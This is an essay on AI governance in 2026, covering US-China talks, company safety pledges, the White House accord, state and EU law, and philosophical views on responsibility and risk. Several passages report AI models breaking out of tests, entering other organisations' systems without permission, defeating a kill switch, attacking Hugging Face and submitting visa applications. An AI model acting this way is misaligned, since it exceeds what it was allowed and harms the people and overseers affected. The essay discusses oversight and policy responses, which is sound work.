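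Sabotage may only cause a delay. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and Iran replaced them. AI researchers would keep their ideas and their copies of the model even if they lost a data centre. Each round of attacks would cause a shorter delay as training became cheaper. Every attack on a nuclear-armed country would also carry some risk of war. Deterrence might back up an agreement, but if it were used alone, the world would depend on frightened governments making repeated guesses.

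### Where the United States and China stand

American and Chinese leaders have begun to talk about AI safety but have not agreed to limit what anyone builds. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed to start a new round of talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials told Chow that the talks could also show Washington how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable. That is a legitimate reason to talk, but Chinese officials will know it too and may be more guarded as a result.

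On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion. This made progress easier, but chip controls are probably the subject China cares about most. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe American accusations that China steals AI technology, but also experts' hopes that the two countries could cooperate on shared weaknesses such as poor cybersecurity.

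After President Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The two announcements used nearly the same words, except for the name of the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the forum a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese government called it a dialogue on AI.

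A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose AI agents that had escaped from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might take the intrusion for an attack by the US government. If they received a warning over the hotline and believed it, they could shut the agents out and wait for an explanation.

The U.S. and Chinese governments have not said enough to show whether the channel would work. Two months after talks on the subject were announced, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what should follow an alert. The article also describes an OpenAI model that entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website during an exercise in June. Neither the U.S. nor China has said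 whether an intrusion like that, with no sign of harm to patients, would justify using the channel.

In November Bessent set out a fuller American agenda that included sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the two countries' experts tested models in the same way, they would be more likely to recognise the same danger, which a stag hunt requires. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

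Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. This goes further than the understanding President Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Compliance would be very hard to verify, because an inspector cannot see whether an officer weighed a decision or merely approved what a computer recommended. The agreement also places no limit on how capable AI may become.

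The leaders still disagree about anything stronger. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi risked little by saying this, since China is behind and a shared slowdown might suit it. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that China is also courting other countries with open-source AI, which would make any later limit harder to enforce. Bessent described an American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

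Nobody can yet tell whether China would keep an agreement on limits, because the United States has not publicly offered one. Opponents of limits often say it never would. China's response to an offer to limit the largest training projects on both sides, with inspections, would reveal much more about its intentions than Xi's speeches do. China might refuse, or it might demand better chips in return. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects the two presidents to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could at least agree on the purpose of their hotline.

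## How governments and companies have governed AI so far

Most AI governance comes from companies' own policies and a handful of laws, while the United States and China discuss a hotline. The table separates what developers must do from what they have only promised, as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Who it covers | Main duties or promises | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | The company that wrote each one | Safeguards for models that reach certain abilities | Mostly the company | Voluntary, and companies can rewrite them |
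| Trump's order of June 2026 | Developers that choose to take part | Early government access to new models | Federal agencies | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Six companies | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Auditors whom the companies hire | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December |
| California's frontier AI law | Large frontier developers | Publishing and following a safety framework, reporting serious incidents | State officials | Binding since January 2026 |
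| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, with faster reporting | State officials | Binding from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers that sell the most capable models in Europe | Assessing and reducing risks, reporting incidents, security | European Commission | Binding since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Nobody | Scientific advice and discussion | Nobody | Under way |
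| British proposal for a G20 compact | Nobody yet | Still to be negotiated | Nobody yet | A proposal |

### What the companies promised

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release and protect the model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly done to meet their commitments. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 per cent. The average for protecting weights was only 17 per cent. That figure may be too low because companies with good security have reasons not to disclose it, but the public had no other way to check.

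Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. It set capability thresholds and listed the safeguards a model would need if it crossed them. Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own versions. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks within limits. Each company chose its own limits, and nobody had the power to penalise a company that ignored them.

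In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop development unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone while competitors continued. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. It would consider delaying development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

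Kaplan's reason is the collective action problem, and he is right that one company pausing alone might achieve little. But Anthropic also had competitors when it promised to stop. Such a promise is valuable mainly because it still applies when stopping would hurt the company's business, so it gives the public little protection if the company can withdraw it at that point. OpenAI had already loosened its own framework in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

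In a statement of 18 November, the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited the company's February decision. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The central charge, that Anthropic is racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, describes the company fairly, and Amodei, who defends a "Race to the Top", would not dispute much of it. The statement is less fair in singling out Anthropic, because its rivals' promises are no firmer. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the centre, has also advised Musk's xAI, which competes with Anthropic. Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay and proposed a law that would bind his company as well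 as others. The law would address the complaint about broken promises if Congress passed it, but the delay is another voluntary measure that Anthropic can end at any time.

OpenAI's pause in September is the best evidence that a company will stop when something goes wrong. According to TechSpot's report on the escape of 20 September, the model's kill switch had also failed. Eight days later OpenAI also halted the launch of a new model over safety concerns. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote Altman as saying that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". Basu reports that Altman also postponed OpenAI's share offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

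These decisions were costly, and no law required them. But OpenAI also decided what the pause covered and what would end it, whereas the manufacturer of a grounded aircraft has to satisfy a regulator before passengers can board again.

### From deregulation to the White House accord

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump cancelled a Biden order that had asked developers to carry out safety evaluations. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes the administration's first year as a systematic dismantling of Biden's AI safety measures. By the spring of 2026, AI models had become so good at hacking that the White House changed its position. In June, Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release (Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review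 of new models*, 2026).

An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The final order also rules out any requirement for a licence or permit, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, so a company can release its model on the thirtieth day even if government testers have found a serious danger. Because the order applies to releases, it would have done little about the attack on Hugging Face, which took place during a test.

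The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly suggested it at a state dinner for President Xi and then drafted it, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

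1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. **An external auditor.** An independent organisation makes the same assessment from outside.
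4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone involved and see that the company acts on them.

The clause about hacking addresses a problem that had already occurred. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. The accord also covers training, which the June order left out. But Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already adopted or promised some of its measures. The accord therefore adds least at the companies that were already the most careful.

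The accord, which Trump calls "morally binding", contains no penalty for breaking it, and companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private (TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). Companies also choose their own financial auditors. One such auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public body that inspects auditors and can punish them, and restricted the other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit. AI auditors have no such body overseeing them and no agreed standards to audit against.

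The people who signed the accord disagree about its purpose. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The text is consistent with both views, because it says that turning the steps into law may make sense over time.

### What has happened since the accord

A task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, and had 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risk and began planning a system for companies to warn the government about breaches and rogue behaviour. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders told companies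 that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting.

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

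This is more than most voluntary agreements achieve in two months, since anyone can now see whether a company has hired an auditor on time. It will be much harder to tell whether the audit is any good. The companies will write their own minimum standards, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet all its deadlines before its auditor has examined any model.

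### State laws and the attempt to override them

The binding American rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties fall on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and let employees report catastrophic dangers without punishment. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

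California's law makes a voluntary practice partly enforceable. A company that violates its own framework now breaks the law, but it can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic would therefore break the law by secretly ignoring a promise to pause, but not by openly withdrawing it.

The reporting rule in California's law also has a gap. A loss of control generally counts as a serious incident only if it causes death or injury. The law also counts a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely, unless it does so in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test, so it is doubtful that OpenAI had to report it, even though near misses of this kind are what regulators most need to hear about.

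The maximum penalty in California is $1 million for each violation. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public, about 80,000 times as much. A fine that small will not deter a company that expects to gain a great deal from breaking the rule, although a state lawsuit could hurt its reputation more than its finances.

The federal government has tried to remove even these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge "onerous" state laws in court, according to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*. The Commerce Department was supposed to identify those laws, but Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that its review was overdue. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a judge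 or Congress to block it.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered Congress a compromise on AI regulation. Their draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

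Compulsory audits would be a large improvement on the accord, and one national rule would be simpler than fifty state rules. The danger for safety campaigners is that Congress removes the state laws and then fails to enforce or update the federal one. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the differing state rules to survive the Democrats' victory in the November midterms, but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

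### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act is the strongest law on frontier models so far. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has this risk. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce any serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. MIRI's draft treaty would instead ban training at a tenth of the EU's threshold.

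These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict a model or take it off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger. A hypothetical company with annual revenue of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

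The Commission also published a code of practice that explains how companies can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does.

The Act is again weakest before a model's release, because it applies to models that companies put on the European market and largely exempts earlier research and testing. A developer that later sells a model must account for risks that arose while building it, but it is unclear how much power the Commission has over a model that an American company uses only internally. If such a model builds its successor, the most dangerous stage of development may happen where European inspectors have the least power. The Commission's enforcement powers are also only four months old, and nobody yet knows whether it would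 use the strongest of them against an American company while Trump is threatening to retaliate against European technology rules.

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public there to pass a security assessment and register with the government. The government can therefore stop a product before its launch, but officials use the rules largely to control political content, so they are weak evidence of how China would handle a dangerous model that produced only politically acceptable content.

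### The United Nations and the G20

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, along with a Global Dialogue where governments can discuss how to regulate AI. The panel can assess evidence but cannot tell governments what to do, and the dialogue's conclusions are not binding. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

Both bodies were in place by September 2026, when world leaders met in New York. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute describes the meeting. The panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and on the same day 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", but Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then asked the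 Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

A declaration by 22 countries has moral weight, but the country with the leading developers has refused to join. Aguirre argues that other governments can still act by shutting companies that fail basic safety requirements out of their markets. The EU is rich enough to make that threat credible, but a small country acting alone would mostly deprive its own people of useful software.

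Britain has proposed an AI compact among members of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. The forum has some advantages over the UN. It includes the United States, China and the EU but is small enough to negotiate in, and the evidence on treaties suggests smaller negotiations do better. Britain will also chair the group in 2027. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce its agreements, and Trump, who opposes global rules, will host its December summit.

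### What international law could add

Four days after Amodei called for a slowdown, the international lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that such warnings require urgent legal efforts to regulate AI internationally. Harold Koh was the US State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama, so he knows how reluctantly the US government accepts new obligations.

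International law already forbids a state from knowingly letting its territory become a source of serious harm to other states. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter that had damaged farms across the American border. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the deaths of British sailors because it had failed to warn their ships about mines in its waters. Another country could make a similar argument against the United States if the US government ignored repeated warnings and an AI system then escaped from an American company, broke into that country's hospital networks and did serious damage.

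The court can normally hear such a case only if both countries accept its jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s. Even if the court heard the case, its judgment would come years after the damage, so preventing an irreversible disaster would take a new agreement.

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose one in two parts. Governments would first sign a convention that set out shared aims and a way of making decisions. They would then add protocols with specific duties, beginning with one on public safety. It would divide AI into four levels:

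- **Low risk:** no international rules.
- **Higher risk:** licences based on common safety standards.
- **Very high risk:** development only in a joint international laboratory.
- **Extreme risk:** a ban until sufficient safety measures exist.

The design combines pacing with a conditional prohibition, so governments that disagree about superintelligence could sign the convention and argue later about where to set each limit. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also want countries to agree early on how to share AI's profits, because sharing is easier to promise before anyone knows who will be rich. Such an agreement could give poorer countries a reason to join.

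The two-part method has had mixed results. Governments signed a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and added the Montreal Protocol two years later. They signed one on climate change in 1992 but took five years to agree on binding cuts in the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States then refused to ratify. Even two years would be slow for AI. A core group of countries could begin sooner, as Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest, but it would need to include the United States and China to cover most frontier developers.

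### Fast promises and slow laws

One reason for optimism is how quickly people acted once they were frightened. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. Within 17 days, 22 countries had signed a declaration, the United States and China had announced a channel for AI incidents, and six rival companies had accepted outside audits. Nothing comparable happened in the first weeks after chemists warned about the ozone layer. Trump went from cancelling safety rules to chairing a safety accord in less than two years.

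A pessimist can reply that AI moved faster than its governance. The first minimum standards under the accord are due about four months after the signing. At the rate METR measured in November, the length of task that AI can complete more than doubles in four months. None of the measures in the table limits how capable a model may be or how quickly a company may improve it. Only the companies themselves interrupted training, and Anthropic's waiting period was also its own decision.

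The timeline supports the pessimist's view. Every binding measure in the table became law before the summer of 2026, and every measure leaders have agreed since is voluntary. Leaders responded to the alarm with promises within weeks, but the EU's enforcement powers took effect more than five years after the Commission proposed the law. Those powers were ready in August 2026 only because officials had started work when few people were worried. Governments that want enforceable limits after the next scare therefore need to draft them before it happens.

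Voluntary commitments can become law. The safety frameworks began as promises, and two years later California required companies to follow them. Legislators could do the same with the accord, and could more easily require audits that companies already undergo. But the companies have less reason to support such a law once the public believes the problem is under control. By mid-February, the auditors should be at work and the task force should have finished. If one of the six companies has missed a deadline by then, the government's response will show how effective the accord is in practice.

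## Who is responsible and who may decide

The promises and laws of recent years came from people who could speak for a company or a government, but nobody can speak for humanity, which has no parliament, court or police. Saying that humanity is responsible for governing AI could mean that everyone will share the blame if it goes wrong, or that particular people have a duty now to create institutions that can act for everyone. The duty matters more than the blame, because a catastrophe could leave nobody to hold to account. But a duty to reduce a danger doesn't give anyone the right to decide how much of it other people must bear, so that right has to be justified separately.

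### Jonas and the duties that come with power

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that new technology creates new duties. He had made the core of the argument in an earlier lecture, *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972). For most of history, people could seriously harm only those near them, so moral rules dealt with neighbours and contemporaries. Modern technology affects the whole planet and people not yet born, and its effects accumulate and often cannot be reversed. Jonas concludes that duties have to grow with power, just as people need a rule against killing because they are able to kill.

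One version of Jonas's new rule is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". He contrasts it with Immanuel Kant's test, which asks whether a person could consistently want everyone to act on the same principle. Someone could, without contradiction, want a pleasant present that leads to humanity's end, so Kant's test does not forbid it. Jonas therefore needs a separate reason why humanity ought to continue, and he admits that he begins by assuming that it should. He addresses the rule to governments rather than individuals because one person's private conduct rarely has effects on that scale.

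Jonas also thinks people's power to act has outgrown their ability to predict the results. When the stakes are this high, he wants the prophecy of doom to count for more than the prophecy of bliss. Dinneen (2014) explains his reasoning in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*. People often discover what they value only when they imagine losing it, so they have a duty to picture possible disasters and let what they imagine affect them. Jonas wanted this effort mainly for slow damage, such as ecological decline, and expected ordinary fear to prevent a nuclear war. AI could do harm suddenly, if a system escapes, or gradually, if people hand over one decision after another.

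The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that rules of this kind forbid too much. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003), he argues that a strong duty of precaution rules out every option, including doing nothing, because each one creates some risk. Judging AI policies only by their worst forecasts runs into the same problem, since a ban on superintelligence might leave people without a defence against an engineered pandemic, and a pause by democracies might let a dictatorship take the lead.

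Jonas has a partial answer, because his rule covers only gambles with humanity's existence or essential nature, so it does not forbid a new medicine or a self-driving car. But when building a technology and refusing to build it might both end in extinction, the rule does not settle the choice, and people still have to compare the probabilities.

Sunstein later proposed a narrower rule in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006). He argues that when a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an option to prevent it later. Buterin's pause button for AI chips would be such an option. Installing it would cost money, but governments could decide later whether to use it. This approach keeps the sound part of Jonas's rule without blocking a technology every time someone makes a frightening forecast. It works only if a warning comes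 early enough for governments to use the option.

Critics have also called Jonas an authoritarian because he wrote that saving humanity might require a tyranny and perhaps deceiving the public. Dinneen replies that Jonas meant these passages as warnings, to frighten people into changing while they could still do so freely. Jonas did identify a real weakness of democracy, which is that elected governments answer to present voters and "the unborn are powerless". In his lecture he asked who should represent the future, but he did not answer.

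### The problem of many hands

Even within one company, it can be hard to say who is responsible for a disaster. The political theorist Dennis Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. When hundreds of people contribute to a decision, punishing a few may be unfair if they could not have prevented the harm, and blaming the whole organisation treats careful staff the same as careless staff.

On the usual view, people are responsible for a harm if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Officials who want to escape blame therefore say that they made no difference, did not know or had no choice. Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that individuals are responsible more often than these excuses suggest.

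People often claim they made no difference by saying "If I don't do it, someone else will", and AI companies use this argument to explain why they keep racing. Thompson points out that if this excuses one person, it excuses everyone else who could say the same, and then nobody is responsible for something that many people did. The excuse therefore doesn't make a company blameless. A company can still argue that the world is safer with it in the race than without it, but that is a prediction, and the company should give the public evidence for it.

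Ignorance is a poor excuse for executives who should have known that a certain kind of mistake was likely. A competent manager, for example, expects rushed staff to neglect safety. If employees warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face, as the New York Times reported, the executives could not plead ignorance, even though nobody had predicted that particular attack. AI companies cannot plead ignorance of the general danger either. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

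People who say they had no choice usually had choices, but only unpleasant ones. Thompson suggests that American regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but could have made them spend more on safety. Similarly, an AI company may be unable to stop for a year because of competition, but still be able to monitor its tests properly.

Even with these arguments, the damage from a disaster can far exceed anything that one person did wrong. Thompson therefore wants organisations to name overseers in advance to find and correct dangerous weaknesses in how the organisation works. If the overseers fail, everyone knows whom to blame. They need to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because people learn most about an organisation by working inside it and making friends there. Evaluators embedded at AI companies will face this problem. A law could reduce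 it by requiring that a public agency pay them and that they move between companies every year or two.

### Whether an unorganised group can be at fault

An overseer needs an organisation to oversee, and no organisation has authority over all the AI companies and the countries where they work. In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held argued that even a random collection of people can deserve blame for failing to organise. In one of her examples, a group could save an injured person if they worked together, but no one could do it alone, and they argue about how to help until the person bleeds to death.

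Held's claim has to satisfy the principle that "ought implies can", which means that people have a duty to do only what they are able to do. In *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, Petersson (2007) illustrates this with a person trapped under a girder that two bystanders could lift together. If the bystanders have no way to communicate, neither deserves blame. If one refuses even to consider what they could do together, that person deserves blame. If both want to lift the girder but argue over whether to pull on "three" or on "ten" until the victim dies, the pair may be at fault as a group, because both were already thinking about what they could do together.

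The United States and China have a channel for discussing AI incidents, and both governments have considered what they could do together. If they fail to agree on limits because each insists on its own terms, and a disaster follows that those limits would have prevented, they will share the blame.

Petersson doubts that an entire population often deserves blame for failing to overthrow a brutal government, since some people may not know how to organise and others may be unable to communicate. Most of the world's eight billion people have even less chance of stopping an AI training run in California. Blaming humanity as a whole would be unfair to nearly all of them, and would draw attention away from the few governments and companies that could act.

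In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins argues that when a group cannot yet make decisions, the duty falls on individuals to take steps towards forming a group that can act. Once that group exists, it has a duty of its own. Her main example in *Group Duties* is a person drowning off a beach. A bystander who cannot swim could still shout for help or offer to hold a rope.

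This makes "ought implies can" much easier to satisfy, because each step only has to be possible for whoever takes it. A scientist can't create an international AI regulator but can call for one, as 400 scientists did in October 2026 together with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). A government can then draft the rules, and another can offer to join.

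People can satisfy such duties with gestures, as when a government signs a declaration and does nothing else. A better test is whether a step makes the next one easier for somebody else to take. A country would meet that test if it passed a law limiting its own developers that took effect once its rivals limited theirs, because the rivals would then know exactly what they could gain by agreeing.

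In *Beyond Individualism*, Collins also argues that citizens of a wealthy and powerful state should help it fulfil its duties, and that individuals should signal their willingness to cooperate with others. An American voter therefore has more to do than a voter in a country with no AI industry. American voters cannot negotiate with China themselves, but they can tell candidates that an agreement would win votes.

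### How large each share should be

Collins explains why people should start to organise, but an AI company has more responsibility than a shopkeeper. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young offers a way to divide this responsibility. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2006) discusses harms that arise from many people's ordinary actions. Someone who buys a cheap shirt made in a sweatshop may have broken no law and meant no harm, but has taken part in the system that produced the shirt. Young argues that such connections create duties of justice even between people who do not share a government, which makes her account useful for a problem that affects the whole world.

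Young considers four things in deciding how much each participant should do. Power is the ability to change the system, and privilege is what someone gains from it. Interest is how much someone would benefit from change. Collective ability means belonging to a group, such as a union or a church, that can already act together. By these criteria, responsibility for AI is shared very unequally.

| | Power and collective ability | Privilege | What they can do | What they cannot do alone |
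|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developers** | Control over their own models, but antitrust law limits joint action | Profits and influence | Admit inspectors, report incidents and offer to slow down if rivals do | Stop their rivals |
| **The United States and China** | Authority over most frontier developers | Economic and military advantage | Pass binding laws and offer each other limits with inspections | Make the other accept |
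| **Other states** | Control over their markets and, in a few cases, over chip production | Varies widely | Set conditions for access to their markets and act together | Regulate foreign laboratories directly |
| **Staff** | Scarce skills and inside knowledge | High pay and shares | Report dangers, refuse work or leave | Change company policy |
| **Citizens** | Votes and campaigns, where these are free | Useful products, for those who can afford them | Vote, campaign and support groups that work across borders | Negotiate a treaty |

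People's interests differ less clearly here than in the clothing industry. Sweatshop workers would gain far more from reform than factory owners would, whereas extinction would kill AI developers along with everyone else. Responsibility therefore depends mostly on power and privilege, and by both measures a few companies and governments have the largest shares.

McKeown's *Individuals as Agents of Justice* develops Young's account into a duty for individuals to take part in global civil society, the campaigns and associations that operate across borders. Citizens of democracies can usually do this without much sacrifice. A citizen of a dictatorship might go to prison for it, and so has a much smaller duty under the principle that "ought implies can."

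Sharing responsibility so widely can make it easier for a company to evade its own share. Young's approach is better for deciding who should work on the problem now, while Thompson's questions about what each person did and knew are better for deciding who was at fault after an accident.

### Whether anyone may impose the risk

A company that trains a dangerous model exposes billions of people to a risk they never accepted. A rule against endangering others without their consent would forbid this, but it would also forbid driving and running airlines or power stations, which all impose small risks on strangers.

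The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a more practical condition, that people may expose someone to a risk if doing so is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition because most people benefit from roads, the same rules apply to every driver, and insurance pays many of the victims. Frontier AI does not yet meet it, because the companies choose the level of risk themselves, their owners collect much of the gain, and no insurer could pay for a catastrophe.

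The risk may also be far larger than people accept from other industries. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is about 1 per cent a year, while Britain's workplace safety regulator treats 1 in 10,000 a year as roughly the highest risk of death that an industry may impose on a member of the public. Hubinger's figure is a personal guess about AI in general, not about the risk that one company adds. But even if it is a hundred times too high, the risk would be at the regulator's limit.

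Consent alone cannot determine whether superintelligence may be built, because restrictions also affect people who never agreed to them. A patient who might have been saved by a treatment that AI discovered could object to a pause in development. That objection is somewhat weaker than the objection of someone put at risk, since exposing a person to a new danger is usually worse than failing to provide a new benefit. Still, if any one person could veto either course, humanity could neither build superintelligence nor prohibit it.

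A majority vote avoids that deadlock and lets people remove leaders who choose badly. Its main defect for decisions about AI is that most of the people at risk have no vote. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population, so a majority of Americans could accept a danger on behalf of billions of foreigners. A national parliament has a much better claim to restrain its own companies than to let them endanger other countries, although restraining them may also deprive foreigners of some benefits.

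Society needs experts to estimate the risk, but they cannot determine from their expertise alone how much risk is acceptable. An engineer can calculate how likely a dam is to fail, but the people living below it should have a say in whether that risk is acceptable. AI experts also disagree widely, and many of them work for the companies whose products they assess. Independent experts should publish their estimates and reasoning, and people who answer to the public should decide how much risk to accept.

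Sharing the benefits of AI fairly would make its risk easier to justify, especially to poorer countries. Someone in Nigeria, where life expectancy is about 55, could gain more from medical progress than someone in Japan, and might reasonably want AI to advance faster. But medical progress does not automatically reach everyone. Malaria still kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children, although doctors know how to prevent and treat it. So the promise of future cures is a weak reason for Nigerians to accept the risk unless rich countries make a binding commitment to pay for them. Even then, poorer countries would need a vote on how AI is limited, because paying for cures would not entitle rich countries to decide for them.

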